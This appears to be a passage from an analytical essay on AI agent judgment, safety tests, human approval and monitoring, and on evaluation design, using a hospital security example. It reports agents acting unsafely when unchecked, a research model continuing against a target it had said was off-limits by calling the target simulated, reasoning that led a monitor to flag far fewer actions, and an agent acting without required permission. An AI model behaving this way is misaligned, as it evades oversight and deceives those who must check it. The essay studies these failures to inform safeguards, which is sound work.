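Newer models also do worse when they cannot safely do what the user asked. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off records of agents at work just before a risky decision and asked 20 models for the next step. The leading companies' models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do the task, and in 27–40% when there was none. General open-weight models, which anyone can download, acted unsafely in 58–83% of cases when there was no safe way. The leading models may have done better because they are more capable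 or because their developers put more work into safety training, but the comparison does not separate these explanations.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that safety depends heavily on the developer. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that newer versions were safer in some model families, but the improvement varied in size. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which earlier steps had already done harm. Under neutral instructions, the flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful next step, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one 76% of the time. Under other instructions, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much more likely to continue the harmful course than the same developers' smaller models.

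#### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to pick the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

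A hospital might seek a second opinion by running an agent five times on each case and following the majority. If the agent makes the wrong choice at random in 20% of its attempts at each case, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if it always misreads the same fifth of cases, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging a model's answers reduced variance but not bias. They point out that an agent often cannot repeat a real-world action, so the hospital would have to take its vote before the agent acts. They also cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, a second model would be less likely to catch the first one's mistake. Their tasks all had known answers, so the results do not cover decisions on which experts disagree.

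#### Whether such tests predict conduct

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers poorly predict how an agent built on the same model will behave. A test question is a few sentences long, draws attention to the moral issue, and usually lists the possible actions. A working agent receives a stream of emails, logs and error messages and has to notice for itself what matters. It builds its own plan from many small steps and reacts to the results, and its harness may add memory and planning that change how it reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents, though they call their evidence preliminary.

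The criticism applies most clearly to Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, in which a model picks one of four listed actions. The simulations by Xu and colleagues last up to 30 rounds but also have fixed options. The criticism applies less to PropensityBench because its agents use tools and can gather information, although the tools are simulated.

In the Anthropic investigation, researchers interrupted the research model's record at various points and asked whether it would take its next step if it knew the target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those cases it then continued the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. Its answers were therefore of little use for predicting how it would act against a real target, because it could always conclude that the target was not real.

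### Asking a person to approve

Many organisations deal with unreliable judgment by having a person approve the agent's actions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the weakness of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to and leave people the rest, including the hardest cases. Because the machine does the routine work, people get less practice and their skills fade. They also struggle to keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails. When it does fail, they have to take over just when the job demands the most skill.

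If an agent handled the hospital's clear alerts, the analysts would see mainly ambiguous ones. They would lose many of the cases that give quick feedback, which reliable intuition depends on.

A better agent can also lead its reviewer to catch a smaller share of its errors. If she catches a share c, the expected harm is N × p × (1 − c) × L. Suppose the agent gets 5% of decisions wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of decisions still go wrong. A better agent gets 1% wrong, but she comes to expect every request to be fine and catches only 10% of the errors. The final error rate is then 0.9%, almost the same as before.

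Approval seems to become routine. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure does not show how many bad ones users approved. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

The agent's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. People might be harder to persuade, but a hospital could show its reviewer the evidence before the agent's argument as a precaution.

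Review still matters, because agents do not reliably become more careful without it. Shang and colleagues changed some scenarios so that nobody could check an action before it took effect. Models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases in which they had originally acted safely. Some of the original actions may have been safe only because someone would have checked them, but a careful agent would have noticed that the check was gone.

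### Making mistakes less costly

A hospital can also lower L, the loss per error, without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose the agent that makes 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate is limited to actions that staff can undo, which cuts the average loss from 10 to 2. The expected harm falls from 1,000 to 200. The hospital might let the agent disconnect a server for ten minutes but not erase it, and keep backups where the agent cannot reach them. A supplier that runs the same agent for many hospitals could cap the total number of servers the copies may isolate in an hour, which would limit the damage from a shared mistake.

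These limits work best when software enforces them. Xu and colleagues told an agent based on GPT-4o that it needed permission for the catastrophic action, and ran at least 1,000 simulations of each of four scenarios. The agent took the action without permission 28 times in all. The written rule worked well, but 28 times would be far too many if the weapons were real. If software had blocked the agent's access to the weapons, the agent could not have launched any.

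The type of software limit also matters. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models would have reasoned just as badly, but they could not have reached outsiders. A filter that judges each action separately would have been less reliable. The filter in Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because those looked like a normal exercise.

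Giving an agent a way to stop also helps. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Xu and colleagues also found that an option to abort greatly reduced catastrophic choices, although agents still made them often.

Limits on what an agent may do help less when the mistake is doing nothing. If the hospital's agent isn't allowed to isolate the server and the copying is a theft, the thief will take the records and nobody can get them back. Disconnecting the server for ten minutes would interrupt the thief and barely disrupt the night shift, but somebody would have to find out what was happening in that time.

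## Evidence that would tell the two positions apart

It may seem enough to watch scores over successive generations of models. If errors keep shrinking, the capability view looks right, and if they level off, the structural view does. But a short series can fit both. Suppose experts lead the best model by 30 percentage points in one generation, 20 in the next and 15 in the third. Two formulas match these numbers exactly, where n is the generation:

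10 + 20 × (1/2)^(n − 1)

60 / (n + 1)

| Generation | Lead if it levels off at 10 | Lead if it falls towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 11.25 | 10 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 6.7 |

A hospital could hardly tell 12.5 from 12. If the model erred in about a fifth of cases, the hospital would need about 25,000 cases for half a point to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, even if it knew the experts' error rate exactly. By the eighth generation about 500 cases would be enough, but the hospital has to decide how much to delegate long before then.

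Knowing the right curve would not settle the dispute either. If the experts kept a permanent 10-point lead over the model, that might only be because they hear things the model is never told. If the lead were zero, the model would be as good as the experts, but both might still be at the error floor. Better evidence comes from tests that vary a decision-maker's information and skill separately.

### The same evidence for experts and models

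In an information-matched comparison, people and models decide the same cases from the same evidence. The hospital could collect past incidents in which investigators later found out whether the copying was theft. It would remove everything learned after the original decision and give the rest to an agent and to analysts who had not worked on those incidents.

If the analysts recognise the thefts and the agent does not, the evidence was good enough and the agent lacked skill. Supporters of the capability view expect this result today, but they expect newer models to catch up. Supporters of the structural view expect the analysts and the agent to fail on many of the same cases. Shared failure supports the structural view but does not prove it, because everyone may have missed the same clue. The analysts' average loss is therefore an upper limit on the error floor, and a later model that does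 better with the same records lowers that limit.

Medicine has come closest to this design. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a model and two physicians received the same data from real emergency visits. Two other physicians decided on the true diagnosis from the entire record, including later visits. The hospital would need to separate the evidence from the answer in the same way.

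In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain into cases that a doctor or a model can work through. Each case starts with the patient's history. The doctor or model then orders tests one at a time, receives the patient's actual results, and decides when to stop. A separate model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 without being told who made it. On 307 cases, four emergency physicians averaged 2.70, while the best model, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 3.41. The physicians missed 33.6% of the conditions that needed urgent treatment, and the model missed 24.8%.

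The model's score shows that the records supported better diagnoses than the physicians made. If only the physicians had been tested, missing evidence might have seemed to explain their mistakes. The score is weaker evidence that the model is better than doctors in general, because the physicians worked in China on translated American cases, each had a different set of patients, and their individual rates of dangerous misses ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%.

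Wu and colleagues also accept that nobody could solve some of the cases, because the decisive evidence never entered the record. *EarlyDx* (2026), another medical benchmark, deals with this by checking each diagnosis against the evidence available when the hospital admitted the patient. A security test needs the same check, but it should count the unsolvable cases separately instead of dropping them, because they are the cases the structural view is about.

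In security, the comparisons are looser. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built at Amazon Web Services recognised 97.1% of staged attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, compared with 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts. But the analysts' figures come from everyday work on other cases under time pressure, so the difference may come from the cases.

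An unfair comparison can also favour the experts. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions from their own experience, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The experts' answers met the standard 92.4% of the time, against 56.9% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. However, the experts answered only 33 questions, all of which they had written, so they already knew what was on the checklists. They had also rewritten the questions until a weaker model failed them, which took about 30 attempts on average. The experts may really be better, but this design can't show how much of the gap comes from their skill.

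### Supplying the missing context

The hospital can also have the same agent decide each case under three conditions. In one it has only the basic records. In another it may search for more and ask people. In the third, someone hands it every relevant fact that anyone in the hospital knew that night. Suppose its average scores are B with the basic records, S when it searches and A when it has all the facts. The share of the missing context that it can recover by itself is then roughly

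(S − B) / (A − B).

A defender of the capability view expects this share to approach 1 as models improve. Someone who holds the structural view expects it to stay well below 1 in ambiguous cases, because the agent cannot obtain some of the facts. If even A is low, either the agent lacks skill or the case depends on something nobody knew.

Wu and colleagues used the same measure for chest pain, and most of the models they tested recovered between two fifths and four fifths of what the full record could give them. In 45% of the cases that a model failed when it chose its own tests, the same model also failed with the whole record, so choosing better tests would not have been enough.

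Yavin, Zadok and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain*, show why a security agent needs such facts. Two online storage folders have identical settings, and a scanner flags both as open to the public. One holds images for a website, so the warning is a false alarm. The other holds payment records, and a manager has signed a document accepting the risk. No agent could distinguish the two folders by their settings alone. Human practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) say that they, too, often can't tell a real problem from a false alarm without such context.

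Yavin and colleagues tested an agent that could search documents of this kind, and it scored 0.83 out of 1 on judging whether systems complied with company policy. They did not test it without the documents, so the score doesn't show how much the documents helped. The authors also work for a company that sells security software.

A decision-maker may use the evidence it has poorly, so a low score doesn't prove that context was missing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared ways of detecting attacks in a simulated company network. One method treated a person or device as more suspicious if it appeared in the same events as a suspicious one. With the same warning signals and a limit of ten false alarms a day, this method raised the share of attacks caught from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several systems.

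Agents built on language models can also waste evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the same 1,247 alerts under five common ways of organising an investigation. It dismissed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts that came from attacks. Often it had searched for related activity, found none, and took that as a sign that the alert was harmless. The researchers then built a process in which one agent commits to a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The requirements for dismissing an alert are stricter than those for passing it to an analyst. With the same model and records, the share of attacks missed fell to 3.1%.

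So the evidence had been there nearly every time, and a hospital that blamed missing context would have been wrong. But Tsegai and colleagues designed the new process after studying mistakes on these same alerts, so the results probably overstate how well it works. All but five of the attack alerts came from scans of a website, which are easier to recognise than a thief using a valid password. The gain came from the harness, although *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) suggests that newer models may need less of this support.

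Added context can also mislead. If someone who knows the truth picks out the one relevant calendar entry, that choice reveals the answer. The hospital should hand over every note from that day, whether the case is a theft or a migration. Sometimes the only missing context is a clearer instruction. Caldwell and colleagues had a rule against guessing passwords by brute force, and some AI judges wrongly applied it to cracking stolen password files. Human graders understood the rule from their training, and more specific wording fixed the models' mistake.

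### Learning from decisions without explanations

The strong structural claim, that no model can learn certain evaluation functions from language, needs a different test. The hospital could train a model on the head of security's past decisions, giving it the evidence she had but not her reasons, and see whether it predicts her decisions in later cases. If the strong claim is true of her ranking, the model should do little better than always guessing her most common choice, however many examples it gets. A defender of the capability view expects the model to predict her decisions about as well as an experienced deputy would.

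Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, ran a similar test on academic publishing. They reduced published articles to short descriptions of the research idea and sorted them into four levels by the journal's standing. In management research, they trained small models on 4,479 descriptions, each labelled only with its level. The best of these models assigned 59.2% of 120 new ideas to the correct level, where guessing would give 25%. Eleven leading general models, working from written criteria, averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was correct for 41.6% of the ideas where the vote was not tied.

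Explanations did not help, since a model that Gong and colleagues rewarded for reasoning its way to the right level reached only 40.3%. The study is still good evidence against a broad form of the strong claim, because a model learned to predict a ranking that no one had put into rules. But a journal's standing is only a proxy for the quality of an idea, and the model may have learned which topics prestigious journals tend to publish. It also had thousands of labelled examples, while the editors relied on their general experience.

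In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb (2026) argues instead that the critical step is to capture experts' reasoning as well as their conclusions. In a comparison on judging the quality of sources, AI judges built from experts' reasoning did much better than general models. But the general models had no expert input, so the result doesn't show that reasons are better than examples. To test this, the hospital could train one model on decisions alone and another on decisions with reasons, then compare them on the same new incidents.

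A failure in this test would not prove the strong claim, since the training records may leave out what convinced the head of security. If the model passes, the test shows only that it makes the same decisions she does, and her decisions may be poor.

### Whether the experts agree

If qualified people disagree about a case, a model has no single answer to learn. Suppose again that the hospital's senior staff split 60–40 in favour of isolating the server. Two of them picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An agent that always isolates the server agrees with a randomly chosen member of staff 60% of the time. That is the best score any agent can get, but it would look like failure.

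Researchers usually correct for agreement that arises by chance. A common measure is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is how often people agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement. If the staff split 60–40 at random on every case, A and C are both 0.52 and κ is 0.

Disagreement can also come from missing facts or carelessness. To distinguish these causes from an unsettled rule, the hospital could ask its experts twice, first with the evidence available at the time and then with everything investigators later learned. In the second round, it would ask what they would want done if the same evidence turned up again. Defenders of the capability view expect most disagreements to disappear once the experts have studied the case properly, while those who hold the structural view expect many to remain, as with the heads of surgery and security.

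Published figures for agreement between experts vary widely with the kind of case. In *SIR-Bench*, security engineers agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, with a κ of 0.87, but the designers had built every case to have a clear answer. In the publishing study, κ among the editors and board members was only 0.047. They agreed more about the order of the ideas than about the exact levels, so they roughly shared a ranking but used different thresholds. Hospital staff might likewise agree on which of two incidents looks worse but not on when to isolate a server. Management can settle such a disagreement by choosing a threshold.

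Written standards may make agreement easier. Two experts who used the standards in Goldfarb's study scored 0.83 and 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to κ. The hospital could measure agreement, write a rule, and measure again on new cases. If agreement rises, the lack of a written rule was part of the problem, and an agent can use the rule too.

Sometimes it is unclear whether people are making mistakes or following a different rule. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case about a road accident that other researchers had already put to 61 US federal judges. The model and the judges received the same legal materials and had to choose which of two states' laws applied. GPT-5 always gave the answer that the experiment's designers defined as legally correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

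The model may have had a skill the judges lacked. But Posner and Saran point out that in half the versions of the case the law was a flexible standard, and the judges may have been using the discretion it allowed. Some legal scholars also think judges should depart from formal law when justice requires it. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, so if they were pursuing justice, they were not doing so in the most obvious way. In Posner and Saran's earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (2026), the model and the judges usually agreed about a war crimes appeal. They differed mainly when precedent went against a sympathetic defendant, and in those cases the model always upheld the conviction.

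Even high agreement among experts can mislead, because they may share a bad habit. They may also agree on a verdict but not on how to reach it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes analysts who reach the same conclusion about an alert, though some check every outside address first and others start with the machine involved. In such cases, there is a clear standard for grading an agent's verdict but not its method.

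### What to fix before the test

The incidents should be more recent than the model's training data, or the model may reproduce memorized answers. In the tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o's training data ended on 30 September 2023, about two weeks before the tutoring study they relied on became public. Gong and colleagues tested only on articles published after June 2025, but they could not confirm what the commercial models had been trained on. A hospital's private incidents are less likely to be in the training data.

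Someone should also choose the cases before seeing any results, because people tend to remember the incidents that fooled somebody. They could, for example, take every large night-time transfer in a given year. New kinds of attack need a separate score. Canale's complete detection system, with thresholds fixed in advance, caught 57% of attacks in fresh simulations but only 17% of those whose types had not been used to tune it.

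The hospital must set the losses in advance too, because they can decide who wins. Take the detection rates for the Amazon agent and the top of the range for analysts, and suppose again that 30% of cases are attacks and that ignoring one costs 100. If a needless isolation costs 40, the agent loses

0.3 × 0.029 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.266 × 40 ≈ 8.3

per case, and the analysts lose 8.6. If the head of surgery's figure of 60 is right, the agent loses 12.0 and the analysts 11.4. Anyone who chose the figure after seeing the results could choose the winner.

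Finally, each side should say what result would change its mind. In the earlier example, a perfect reader of the records lost 14 per case. A defender of the capability view might concede if, after two more generations of models, agents that are free to search and ask still lose about 14 but lose less than 5 when someone gives them the missing facts. An opponent might concede if agents cut the loss below 5 through their own inquiries. Someone who holds the strong claim could concede if a model trained only on the head of security's decisions predicts new ones as well as her deputy does.

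### When a view can no longer be wrong

The structural view becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders decide whether a task needs judgment by checking whether AI still fails at it. Forecasting seemed to require judgment when professionals were far ahead of AI systems. Now that the two are nearly level, someone could say that it was only calculation all along. Defenders can avoid this problem by publishing a dated list of judgment-heavy tasks, chosen for features that don't depend on AI, such as the lack of an easy and agreed test. The weak claim that some information will always be missing also needs an error rate, because it is compatible with one error in three and with one in a million.

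The capability view has the opposite problem, because its defenders can blame every failure on the current model and say that the next one will do better. Since there is always a next model, no number of failures could prove them wrong. They can also say that a better agent would have found the missing fact, even if the only person who knew it couldn't be reached. To make the claim testable, they should name a date or a model generation by which the errors will be gone. For a particular failure, they should identify a clue that a better agent would have used, or an inquiry that would have produced the answer in time. If nobody can find either, and the best human investigators did no better than guessing from the same evidence, there is no good reason to blame the model. That conclusion should be revised if a later model reliably solves such cases from the same records, since this would show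 that the records contained enough evidence.
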